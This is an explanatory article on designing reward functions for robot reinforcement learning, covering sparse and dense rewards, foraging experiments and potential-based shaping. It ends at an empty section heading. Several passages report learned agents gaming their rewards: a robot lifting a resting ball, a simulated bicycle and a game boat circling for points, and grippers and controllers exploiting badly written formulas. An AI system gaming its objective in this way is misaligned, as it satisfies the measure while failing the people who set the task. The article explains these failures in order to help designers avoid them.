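# Hand-written reward functions in robot learning: what human knowledge they encode and how they get reinforcement learning started

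## Reward, learning and the phase with no feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and over many trials it shifts towards the actions that bring the largest total. Roboticists have used the method since the early 1990s on wheeled robots that push boxes, arms that fit pegs into holes, helicopters and four-legged walking robots. Part of its appeal is that nobody has to work out the motor commands. A programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores each step of the robot's behaviour, and the robot learns through practice to behave in a way that scores well.

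Writing the formula still takes knowledge. The obvious reward is given only for finishing the task, and a robot that starts out moving at random may never finish it. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, which act as hints, and usually penalties for things like straining a motor or moving jerkily. Each added term encodes something a person knows about the task, the machine or the kind of movement people will tolerate. Why robots need these hints, and how a hint can do harm, depends on how the robot's behaviour changes in response to the number it receives after each step.

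### From rewards to a policy

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, by Kober, Bagnell and Peters, uses the example of an arm that plays table tennis. The state is the situation at one moment, here the position and speed of the ball and of the arm's joints. An action is what the robot does next, such as the torque it sends to each motor. The robot learns a policy, which is the rule for choosing an action from the state. The reward might depend on whether the shot succeeds, with a deduction for the energy used.

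A good shot takes a whole run of actions, so the robot has to aim at the sum of rewards over a trial, which is the return. Later rewards usually count for less:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number below 1. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching the end of a corridor and nothing before that, with γ at 0.99. If it arrives on its 72nd step, the return from the start is 10 × 0.99⁷¹, or about 4.9. If it arrives on its 110th step, the return is about 3.3. Arriving sooner therefore gives a higher return, even though the reward has no term for speed.

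The value of a state is the return the robot can expect from that state onward. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the robot can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The difficulty is finding correct Q-values, because a robot that has them can act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q-value in each state.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, finds them by correcting guesses. In its simplest form it keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Each time the robot takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in a new state s′, it changes one entry:

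Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The update mixes the old guess of the Q-value with a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much weight the new guess gets.

In the corridor example, α is 0.2 and every table entry starts at zero. The first time the robot crosses the end line, the entry for that last step becomes 0.2 × 10 = 2. On the next run, the entry for the step before it becomes 0.2 × 0.99 × 2, about 0.4, and the last step's entry rises to 3.6. If the robot repeats its route, the reward affects one earlier step with each run, until the entries near the start are also higher for the right direction.

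The update does not depend on who chose the action, so a robot can improve its Q-values while a person or another program drives. Researchers call this off-policy learning. When the robot chooses its own actions, it must keep trying some that do not look best, because it can learn nothing about an action it never takes.

### Why learning stalls

If the robot never reaches the end line, every reward is zero. The table entries also start at zero, so every update computes 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (0 + 0.99 × 0), which is zero, and the table stays the same however long the robot drives. Starting from other numbers does not help much, because the entries then change in ways unrelated to where the reward lies.

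Changing the algorithm does not get round this. Policy-gradient methods do without a table and adjust the policy's own parameters. The robot runs m trials and estimates which small change to the parameters would raise the return. George Washington University's *Addressing Sparse Rewards* discusses an estimate of this kind, in essence:

ĝ = (1/m) · Σᵢ R(τᵢ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The term π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action it took at step t, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. R(τᵢ) is the return of trial i. It multiplies the gradient term for every action in the trial, so actions from high-scoring trials get a larger push. If every return is zero, the whole sum is zero and the policy does not change. If every trial earns the same non-zero return, the pushes cancel out on average, which doesn't help either. Kober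 and colleagues give the general rule that a learner has to observe some variation in reward before it can tell a better policy from a worse one.

The no-reward phase is the early part of training, before the robot has received any reward. Its length depends on luck, and the odds of reaching a reward fall very quickly as tasks get longer. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a robot choosing at random succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. At ten seconds an attempt, that takes about four months without a pause. A task with twenty such choices takes about 1.1 trillion attempts on average.

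With immediate feedback on every choice, an ideal learner would make far fewer mistakes before its first success, averaging one and a half per choice, or 15 in all. Doubling the length of the task would only double the mistakes. This is the argument for hints, though it assumes that the feedback is always correct.

Real robots face much larger spaces than four options. Smart's doctoral thesis, *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2002), gives the example of a robot with 24 sonar sensors. Even if each sensor is reduced to two readings, near and far, the robot has 2²⁴ states, nearly 17 million. The time a random walk takes to reach a rewarded state grows exponentially with the size of the environment. Systematic exploration can reduce this to polynomial growth, but Smart judged it not very practical for the robots in question.

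Learning is also harder on a physical robot because random commands tend to cancel out. If the robot receives a command to go full speed forward for a tenth of a second and then another to go full speed back, inertia and slack in the gears absorb both. A bad command can also drive the robot into a wall. Smart's robot could work for only about six hours per session.

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives an example from outside robotics of learning that stalls when success is rare. Video-generating models were trained to solve puzzles with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On mazes, which the model already solved 66.1% of the time, a thousand training steps raised the success rate to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, the same number of steps raised it only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

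### Sparse and dense rewards

*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (Smart and Kaelbling, 2002) uses the usual names for two kinds of reward function, sparse and dense. A sparse reward is zero except in a few places. For a robot that must reach a target without hitting anything, it might be 1 at the target, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A dense reward is non-zero most of the time. The paper's example for the same task is the sum of the distances to the obstacles, divided by the distance to the target.

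A frequent reward helps a robot start learning if it differs between a step in a good direction and a step in a bad one. Being non-zero is not enough, because a penalty of 1 for every step is the same whichever way the robot turns.

Smart and Kaelbling chose sparse rewards for their own robot, a B21r, which is a wheeled indoor machine with a laser range-finder. One of its tasks was to drive to the end of a corridor about two metres wide. A fixed rule set the forward speed at 0.4 metres per second in the middle of the corridor, lower towards the sides and zero within 30 centimetres of a wall. The robot had to learn only how fast to turn. It chose a turning speed three times a second, based on its distance to the end of the corridor, its position between the walls and its angle to a point 20 metres ahead on the centre line. The reward was 10 for reaching the end and zero for everything else.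 Smart calls this a very poor reward for the task and says that it was meant to make learning hard.

The learning program got past the period with no reward by first learning while something else drove the robot. In phase one, either a simple controller, which took a few minutes to write, or a person with a joystick steered the robot to the end of the corridor. The program updated its Q-values from the resulting states, actions and rewards. Because the measurements were continuous, it estimated Q-values from similar past examples instead of keeping a table. In phase two, the learned policy took over the steering and improved by ordinary trial and error, with a random variation on about one action in five.

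They ran the experiment once with each kind of driver, using a longer corridor for the joystick. Lengths are in steps:

| Driver in phase one | Phase-one runs | Average example | Shortest example | Best human driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller | 30 | 110.12 | 92 | 72.1 |
| Person with joystick | 10 | 189.1 | 154 | 105 |

After 30 runs driven by the controller, the learned policy was already significantly faster than the shortest run it had observed. It got worse for a while after taking over, as it reached situations that the controller had never produced. After 35 phase-two runs, its average was statistically indistinguishable from the best that one of the researchers could do with the joystick. In the graphs, "optimal" means that researcher's best performance, and a better driver might have set a harder standard.

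The joystick experiment reached the same final level of performance from much worse demonstrations. The shortest demonstration was almost 50% longer than the best human run, because the driver deliberately weaved to expose the learner to more situations. Ten such runs were enough. The demonstrations therefore helped by showing the learner the reward and a variety of states from which it could reach the reward, rather than by giving it good driving to copy.

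To find out how much time the driver had saved, Smart and Kaelbling simulated the same kind of robot in a 10-metre corridor and had it turn at random. Even at the most favourable turning speed, the simulated robot took slightly over two hours to reach the end and receive its first reward. With the driver, the real robot needed about two hours of training per experiment to learn the task.

The comparison has limits. Smart and Kaelbling grant that a better-informed way of choosing actions would beat pure chance, but argue that a standard learner has no such information. The real robot also had help besides the driver, since someone had written a rule that slowed it near walls and picked three measurements that suit corridors. The reward contained almost no human knowledge because people had supplied so much of it through the driving, the speed rule and the choice of measurements.

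Corridor walls also help by keeping a lost robot roughly on course. In an open space, the no-reward phase was far worse. Smart and Kaelbling simulated a robot that had to come within 20 centimetres of a target, started it facing the target with no obstacles in the way, and gave it a week of simulated time. From one metre away, 46.2% of random runs succeeded, after 2.03 hours on average. From three metres, only 18.7% did, after 6.54 hours. Driving straight to the target from three metres takes about 28 seconds at the real task's speed of 0.1 metres per second. With an obstacle added and a person driving first, the real robot again learned in about two hours, but it needed fifteen example runs before it could reach the target even occasionally by itself.

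### The designer's dilemma

Since sparse rewards are so hard to learn from, an obvious alternative is to write dense ones. Smart tried the method on a simulated car on a line, with a reward that measured progress after every action. The method needed no driver and came close to its final performance in fewer than 20 runs.

Dense rewards are harder to write than sparse ones. A sparse reward usually corresponds to an easily named event, such as arriving or crashing, but the designer of a dense reward has to know what the formula does in every situation the robot might get into. Smart's suggested dense reward for the corridor shows how easily this goes wrong. It is the distance to the nearest wall minus the distance to the end, so it rewards the robot both for keeping to the middle and for approaching the end. But in mid-corridor, within the last metre, the formula turns positive. A robot circling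 half a metre short of the end would collect roughly a quarter of a point per step, which adds up to about 25 with a discount factor of 0.99 if it never stops. Reaching the end stops these rewards, and even a bonus of 10 for arriving would not make up for them. Smart offered the formula only as an illustration and trained no robot on it.

Robots sometimes exploit gaps between a hand-written reward and the intended task. In a ball-paddling task, where the aim is to keep a ball bouncing on a racket, Kober and colleagues note that a reward for bringing the ball near a desired height can lead the robot to rest the ball on the racket and lift it. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) describes a similar failure with an expert's reward for opening a drawer. The reward is higher when the gripper is closer to the handle, so the gripper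 can end up pressing on the handle from the outside, where it is close but badly placed to pull.

More computing power, which lets simulators run many copies of a robot in parallel, has eased the dilemma but not ended it. In *FlashRFCL*, Choi, Tao and Christensen (2026) find that sparse rewards often require a prohibitive amount of exploration on tasks of practical interest, while dense rewards need careful shaping for each task and can lead to poor policies that exploit the formula. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that hand-written dense rewards are brittle when the surroundings or the arrangement of objects change. Some programs instead estimate progress from camera images, but according to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), an inaccurate estimate can draw the policy towards states that only look like success.

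*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) observes that many recent robot studies use only a sparse reward for the outcome. Others write denser rewards by hand or learn them from data. The argument for sparse rewards is that a reward defines what the robot seeks, so rewarding a subgoal makes the robot seek it for its own sake. Knowledge of how to do the task can enter some other way, as it did through the joystick. But the joystick requires a driver who can already reach the goal, however clumsily, and few people could steer a dozen leg joints by hand. Where no such driver exists, the obvious alternative is to put hints in the reward. One way to make these hints safer is to reward changes in a potential function, which assigns a number to each state.

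A reward function can contain five kinds of knowledge, and few contain all of them. The corridor reward had only the first.

- What counts as success: the end of the corridor, a ball back over the net, an open drawer.
- The order of subtasks. A gripper has to take hold of a handle before it pulls.
- How to measure progress, which means choosing a quantity that improves as the robot gets nearer to success and does not improve otherwise. The distance from gripper to handle fails this test once the gripper is on the wrong side.
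- The limits of the machine. Hitting a table-tennis ball very hard may score well and shorten the life of the arm.
- The acceptable manner of moving. Two robots may both reach the end of a corridor, one smoothly and one swerving from wall to wall, and people will want only the smooth one in their building.

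## Foraging robots in 1994: rewards for subgoals and for progress

In 1994 Maja Matarić, a doctoral student at MIT, trained small wheeled robots to find pucks and carry them to a home area, a task roboticists call foraging. She used three reward functions, each containing more knowledge than the one before, and measured how much of the task the robots learned in fifteen minutes. In her thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994), she wrote that a reward function "implicitly encodes domain knowledge", and that this knowledge biases what a robot can learn.

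Matarić thought the bias was worth accepting. Some earlier researchers had kept rewards minimal, which reduces the bias, but she argued that a minimal reward cripples a learner in a noisy and changing world. She objected that designers usually put their knowledge into rewards ad hoc. In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996), a short summary of the work, she wrote that reinforcement learning methods hide knowledge in the reward instead of encoding it explicitly. She proposed two ways to build that knowledge into rewards more systematically, which were to reward subgoals and to reward measurable progress.

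### What the robots could already do

Up to four robots learned independently at the same time, in a space small enough that they often got in each other's way. Each had a gripper, bump sensors, infrared sensors for nearby obstacles, and a radio for finding its position and detecting other robots.

Matarić gave the robots four ready-made behaviours, so they did not have to learn how to move: wandering without hitting things, homing (driving to the home area), dispersion (moving away from other robots) and resting. She also built in three reflexes. A robot closed its gripper when a puck came between its fingers, dropped the puck on reaching home, and turned away from any obstacle that came too close. She built these in rather than have the robots learn them because a robot that learns about obstacles by hitting them may break, and because gripping needs a fast, accurate response from the motors.

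The robots had to learn when to use each behaviour. Each robot's situation was defined by whether it was carrying a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether it was night. Matarić added the internal clock that determined night, along with the resting behaviour, to make the task richer. Four yes-or-no conditions give 2⁴ = 16 situations, and with four behaviours to choose from in each, the robot had to fill in a table of 64 entries. Smart's sonar robot would have needed millions of entries.

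All 64 entries started at 50. A robot kept up one behaviour until something changed its situation, such as nightfall or the arrival of another robot. The program then credited any reward to the entry for the situation and behaviour that had just ended. Next, it chose a behaviour the robot had not yet tried in the new situation or, if the robot had tried them all, the one with the highest entry.

### Three reward functions

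The three reward functions were:

R₁ = reward for delivering a puck

R₂ = R_E, the rewards and punishments for five events

R₃ = R_E + R_H + R_I

R_H and R_I are progress estimators, which give rewards while a behaviour is still going on, whereas an event reward arrives once, when something happens. R_H measures progress towards home and R_I measures progress away from another robot, which Matarić calls an intruder. The thesis gives the sign of each reward but not its size.

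| Term | Reward | Knowledge in it | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a puck at home | Positive | What counts as success | R₁, R₂, R₃ |
| Grasping a puck | Positive | A robot must pick a puck up before it can deliver it | R₂, R₃ |
| Dropping a puck elsewhere | Negative | A puck is worth nothing until it is home | R₂, R₃ |
| Being at home when night ends | Positive | Robots should spend the night at home | R₂, R₃ |
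| Being away from home when night ends | Negative | The same | R₂, R₃ |
| R_H, only while carrying a puck | Positive for getting nearer home, negative for getting farther away, otherwise zero | Distance to home measures progress, but only for a loaded robot | R₃ |
| R_I, only while another robot is near | Positive if the distance between them grows, otherwise negative | Robots that crowd together hold each other up | R₃ |

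Only some of these terms are hints. Grasping a puck is a step towards delivering one, so a reward for it guides the robot towards deliveries, which are already rewarded. Spending the night at home doesn't help the robot deliver pucks, so the two rewards for it add a second task.

The designer must also know when to apply the homing term, because a reward for staying close to home would discourage a robot without a puck from leaving to find one. No term measures progress towards finding a puck, and the results later showed the effect of this gap.

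Matarić tried weighting the three parts of R₃ differently, but this made learning neither faster nor more stable. She attributed the result to the subgoals being independent of one another.

### What the robots learned

Matarić ran 60 trials of 15 minutes, 20 for each reward function. Most had settled after about ten minutes. She scored each trial by the share of the correct policy that the robot had learned. She wrote this policy by hand, choosing the best behaviour for each of the 16 situations based on her earlier foraging experiments, and tested it against alternatives.

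With the delivery reward alone, the robots learned at most a third of the policy. With rewards for five events, they learned at least half, and about 60% on average. When the progress estimators were added, they learned at least two thirds. For comparison, a robot that picked one behaviour at random for each situation would match a quarter of the policy on average.

The robots rewarded only for delivery learned the same few entries every time, those where the reward followed directly and reliably from the behaviour. The robots with event rewards learned more of the table, but they tended to wander and grasp for too long at the expense of homing, where the reward takes longer to arrive.

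With progress estimators, every entry that involved carrying a puck settled quickly. Entries for finding pucks took longer, and their values tended to oscillate at first, because a robot could wander correctly for a long time before it met a puck and be interrupted repeatedly by obstacles, other robots or nightfall. Some situations, such as nightfall while a robot was carrying a puck and avoiding another robot, came up too rarely for the robots to try every behaviour in them.

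Matarić printed the final table of one robot trained with R₃. The highest-scoring behaviour matches the hand-written policy in 15 of the 16 situations. The exception is when the robot is carrying a puck in the daytime, away from home, with another robot nearby. The correct behaviour is homing, which scored 95, but wandering scored 100. The scores may be close because either behaviour can take the robot away from its neighbour and so earn the intruder reward.

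Adding robots slowed learning under all three reward functions, most of all under the delivery reward. Only dispersion benefited from having more robots, because they got more practice at it.

### How a progress estimator helps

Matarić gives three reasons why progress estimators should help, and the first concerns lucky rewards. Suppose a robot carrying a puck is wandering and happens to enter the home area. It drops the puck and receives the delivery reward, which the program credits to wandering. Later it tries homing, but another robot gets in its way and homing receives no reward. The table now wrongly favours wandering over homing.

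With invented values of 1 point for each step nearer home and −1 for each step farther away, a homing robot interrupted after eight steps has earned 8 points, while a wandering robot that took four steps nearer and four farther has earned zero. Wandering may sometimes score well by luck, but over several attempts homing earns more. If the penalty for retreating were smaller than the reward for approaching, a robot could gain points by driving back and forth. A later proof shows which added rewards avoid this kind of problem.

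The second reason is sensor noise. A faulty reading can trigger a false event and an undeserved punishment, but one such mistake matters less when the robot also gets frequent progress rewards. The progress rewards in this experiment were noisy too. Radio delays often gave the robots wrong positions, so they misjudged whether they were getting closer to home. The puck-carrying entries still converged quickly, so these errors cannot have been bad enough to hide the robots' real progress.

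The third is pointless repetition. Any behaviour might eventually bring a reward, so a robot has no obvious reason to stop one that isn't working. Matarić's program made a robot try something else if the estimators showed no progress for a fixed time. A timer that ignored progress would also have ended behaviours that were working.

### How much of the gain came from the reward

The experiment is weaker evidence for richer rewards than its three scores suggest, because more than the reward changed between conditions. The robots with the delivery reward used Q-learning, which passes part of a later reward back to earlier choices. The robots with the other two reward functions used a simpler rule, in which each table entry is the running total of the rewards for one behaviour b in one situation c:

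A(c, b) = Σₜ R(c, t)

Matarić did not report results for Q-learning with the event rewards, or for the running total with the delivery reward alone. Without these results, nobody can tell how much of the rise from a third to 60% came from the reward and how much from the learning rule. Matarić gives some reason to think the rule mattered. She explains that Q-learning could not use its main advantage here, because what happened to a robot next depended so much on the other robots that its behaviours followed no useful order.

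Comparing R₂ with R₃ involves fewer confounds, since both used the running total. But the progress estimators also ended unproductive behaviours, so the robots with R₃ explored differently as well as receiving more rewards. Another group with the same cut-offs but no progress rewards would have separated the two effects.

The scoring also favoured the richer rewards. In five of the 16 situations, all at night, the correct behaviour is to rest or to go home without a puck. Neither helps a robot deliver pucks, so a robot rewarded only for delivery had no reason to learn them. Even a perfect learner with that reward would have had reason to match the correct behaviour in only 11 of the 16 situations, or 69%. Part of the robot's low score therefore reflects behaviour that its reward didn't cover.

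The score also gives every situation equal weight, including four in which the robot is at home with a puck. The dropping reflex ends those four almost immediately. A count of delivered pucks would have been closer to what people want from a foraging robot.

Finally, most of the expertise lay outside the reward functions. The homing behaviour already contained the knowledge of how to get home, and the four questions determined which facts the robot attended to. Someone who had worked out all this could have written the policy by hand, and Matarić did so to evaluate what the robots had learned. She argued that even this reduced problem was too hard for a robot to learn in a quarter of an hour from a single delayed reward. The experiment supports that claim, at least for the version of Q-learning she used.

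### The same question with one learning rule

In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999), Tucker Balch compared different rewards for foraging robots that all used the same learning rule, Q-learning. The robots had to collect red and blue objects and take each to the bin of its own colour. They had six ready-made behaviours, such as "acquire red" and "deliver blue", and nine yes-or-no features described their situation.

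Balch tested three rewards. The local reward went to a robot when it delivered an object itself. The global reward went to every robot on the team when any of them delivered one. The shaped reward, adapted from Matarić's, added rewards for picking up an object and moving towards the bin with it, and penalties for moving away or dropping it in the wrong place. Balch left out the intruder term because the ready-made behaviours already steered robots away from each other.

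Balch also gave a small penalty for uneventful steps, where Matarić had given zero, because he had found that Q-learning converges faster with the penalty. The penalty can encourage exploration even though it carries no information about where the bin is, because repeated penalties lower an action's estimated value below those of actions the robot has tried less.

The simulated field was 10 metres square, with 40 objects, five obstacles and between one and eight robots. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, reports 12,000 ten-minute runs. Teams with local rewards and teams with shaped rewards collected almost the same number of objects, and neither differed significantly from Balch's best hand-programmed team. Teams with the global reward did worse. That reward also reinforces whatever a robot happens to be doing when a teammate makes a delivery, which is Matarić's problem of lucky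 rewards on a larger scale.

The shaped reward's one advantage was that policies settled soonest with it in eight-robot teams, though the local reward had caught up by the end of training. Balch concluded that designers should generally prefer the plain reward, which is more general and has "less programmer bias", and use shaped rewards only when learning has to be quick.

These results fit Matarić's better than they first appear to, because the two experiments allowed very different amounts of practice. Balch's robots trained for 300 ten-minute trials, or 50 hours, while Matarić's trained for only 15 minutes. Balch's tests of the controllers on real Nomad 150 robots give an idea of how long a first reward might take. A single robot with a random policy delivered one object in five ten-minute trials. At that rate, a robot would make dozens of deliveries in 50 hours but probably none in 15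 minutes. Shaping therefore matters most when practice is scarce, as it usually is on physical robots.

Balch worked around the shortage by training in simulation. After 300 simulated trials with the local reward, a single real robot delivered an average of 8.4 objects in ten minutes, up from 0.2. A pair delivered 14.6, up from 0.4. Balch did not repeat these tests with the shaped reward, so the finding that the two rewards eventually lead to equal performance is based on simulation.

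### What the reward makes robots learn

Balch's experiments also give some support to Matarić's statement about bias. Balch measured how much the policies within a team differed. For every team size but one, the shaped reward produced the most similar policies, because it gave the robots more uniform guidance. In foraging, the more uniform teams collected more.

In simulated soccer, the important choice was between local and global rewards. With local rewards, each robot was rewarded for its own goals and punished if it was nearest the ball when the other side scored. All four robots learned to play as forwards, and they lost by an average of four points to six. A goalkeeper could be punished but never rewarded, so no robot had a reason to become one. With a global reward, shared by the whole team, some robots learned to defend, and the teams won by six points to four.

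Rewards for keeping clear of other robots have a similar weakness. Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, studied foraging robots that learn which method to use when a collision is about to happen. An earlier reward scored each robot by the share of time it lost to avoiding collisions:

time spent avoiding ÷ (time spent avoiding + time spent foraging)

A lower share is better, and each robot can measure it with its own clock. But robots that reduced their own lost time often did so at others' expense, and the swarm collected less. Kaminka and Douchan corrected the reward by adding an estimate of how the swarm would do without that robot, so that a robot gains only by helping the group. Matarić's intruder term also rewards each robot for getting clear of other robots, regardless of the effect on them, though her experiment did not test whether this reduced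 the number of pucks the group collected.

Designers still use both of Matarić's methods. *Shape Formation for the Cooperative Transportation of Arbitrary Objects* (2026) describes robots that gather under an object to carry it together. Each robot's reward depends on how much its distance to the object's outline has changed since the last step, so larger movements count for more. Other terms penalise collisions and reward the robots for sharing the load evenly.

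*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses rewards for events to train two simulated agents to cook and serve food. The agents split the reward for each dish delivered, but extra rewards for steps such as cooking ingredients or washing dishes go only to the agent that did the work. The designers reduce these extra rewards towards zero during training, so the agents get help while deliveries are rare and learn mainly from deliveries by the end.

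## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles: when a hint changes the task

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. To help it find the way, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point.

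Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the balancing half of the task. At each time step the program receives the angle of the handlebars and how fast they are turning, along with the angle, speed and acceleration of the bicycle's lean. It then chooses from nine combinations of how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. The reward is −1 for falling over and 0 otherwise. To master the task, the program has to keep the bicycle upright for 1,000 seconds, long enough to ride 2.8 kilometres.

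An untrained program soon falls, so it gets feedback on its balance almost at once. It is very unlikely to reach a distant goal by chance, and the hint was supposed to help with this. Even so, Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, notes that the program needed thousands of practice rides to learn not to fall and thousands more to learn to ride towards a goal. Its riding still looked rather unsteady after that.

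The circles make sense if you add up the rewards. Suppose the goal is a kilometre away, as in later versions of the task, and the program earns one point for every metre the bicycle moves closer to it. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. One lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius earns about 40 points, because the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer on one half of the lap and loses no points for moving away on the other. After 25 laps, a little over three kilometres of riding, the program has earned as much as it would have by reaching the goal, and it can keep earning more. Circling earns only about a third as much per metre as riding straight, but it may have been all the program could manage, since according to Cook it never learned to ride in a straight line.

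Later researchers avoided the problem by also penalizing movement away from the goal. In *Model-Free Least Squares Policy Iteration*, Lagoudakis and Parr based their simulator on the same bicycle model and used a hint of one hundredth of the net change in distance to the goal, in metres, so the hints over a full lap of a circle add up to zero. Their program learned from short, completely random rides. Its successful policies usually reached the goal after about a kilometre of riding, although the bicycle started pointing 90 degrees away from it.

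They admitted to "some slight unease" about how much shaping and tuning this had taken. To check that the hints alone were not enough, they set the discount factor to zero, so that the program considered only the next reward. The bicycle crashed immediately every time, which showed that the program still had to learn to take later rewards into account.

Martin (2004), in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, penalised the square of the angle between the bicycle's heading and the goal, plus ten times the square of its lean. A bicycle riding in circles incurs the heading penalty for most of every lap. Martin's program rode stably after 40 to 60 falls, partly because of this hint and partly because it learned a model of how the bicycle moves and used that model to plan.

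### The arithmetic of a loop

Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a line of four positions with the goal just past the last one. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100, and there is no discounting. To help the bicycle learn faster, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward. The designer can also subtract 3 for each step back.

| Reward | Step forward | Step back | One of each | Straight to the goal |
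|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| With the bonus | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| With the bonus and the charge | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the bonus alone, the bicycle gains 1 point each time it takes a step forward and a step back to where it started. It can always earn more by delaying its arrival, and after 107 of these loops it has earned more than it would from the direct ride. With the charge added, the bicycle loses 2 points per loop, the same as with no hint.

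The direct ride still earns 9 points more than it did originally, but so does every other route from the first position to the goal, so the ranking of the routes doesn't change. A bicycle that goes forward, back and forward again collects two bonuses and one penalty, which add up to a single bonus.

### Hints that cancel out

The bonus and the charge together come from a potential function, written Φ (phi). In Klassen's example the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. The hint for any step is the change in potential. When the return discounts later rewards, the hint needs the same discount factor:

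F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding a hint of this form to any task leaves its optimal policies unchanged. This holds for any potential function, even a very bad guess about which states are good.

One proof adds up the hints over a whole trial. If the robot passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the discounted sum begins:

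[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second. The same happens to the potential of every state in between, so that only the two ends are left:

total of all hints = γⁿ·Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The same is true of a trial that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γⁿ shrinks towards zero. The robot doesn't control which state it starts in, so the hints change the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best.

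The other proof shows what happens to the Q-values. Correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the Q-value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ·max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here R is the task's own reward and E means the average over everything that might happen next. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again:

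Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The middle of the bracket now contains the hint. Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s) gives:

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R + F(s, s′) + γ·max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the hint added. When γ is below 1, only one set of Q-values satisfies it, so the correct Q-values with the hint are the old ones minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, so subtracting it doesn't change which action has the highest Q-value.

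The subtraction also explains how a hint can speed up learning without changing what the robot should learn. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a Q-learning program with a fixed potential learns exactly like one without hints whose table entries each start out higher by the potential of their state. In the corridor experiment, every entry started at zero, so the robot had no indication of which states were promising. Adding a potential has the same effect as filling in the table beforehand with the designer's guesses.

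The best possible guess is the true value of each state. With that potential, the best action in any state earns zero on average and every worse action earns less, so the robot finds out at once whether it chose well. A designer who knew the true values would not need to train the robot, but a rough estimate may be easy to write down.

### What makes other hints unsafe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a hint without the potential form may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the task. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* explain that any such hint changes the optimal policy for some combination of task reward and physical behaviour.

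Loops show why, at least without discounting. Suppose the robot can get from any state to any other, and the hints around every closed loop add up to zero. Then all routes between two states collect the same total, so the designer could pick a starting state and define the potential of every other state as the total collected on the way there. If a hint has no potential, then, some loop must have a total other than zero. If that total is positive, the robot can keep collecting reward by repeating the loop. If it is negative, the hint discourages a loop that the task may require, such as a security robot's patrol.

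DeepMind (2020) gives an example from the boat-racing video game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat could then earn the most reward by going in circles.

The converse concerns hints that must be safe in every task, but a designer usually has only one task. Martin's penalty is not a change in potential, but a bicycle that keeps moving and pointing at the goal will get there. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the theorem by identifying all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A hint that is not a change in potential may therefore be harmless, but the designer has to check.

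A safe hint cannot fix a bad task reward, because it only preserves the policies that score best under that reward. Cook found good task rewards for a bicycle surprisingly hard to write. His controller tried each action in the simulator before choosing one. When he rewarded it for staying upright, it almost stopped moving and balanced by spinning the handlebars in circles. When he rewarded speed, it swooped from side to side, because each swoop made it briefly faster. When he rewarded riding in a straight line, it rode perfectly straight and fell over, because avoiding the fall would have meant turning.

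He had more success when he gave up on rewards. People who practised on the simulated bicycle told him they paid attention to its lean. He built a controller of two artificial neurons around this advice, and it worked almost immediately.

### How a trial ends

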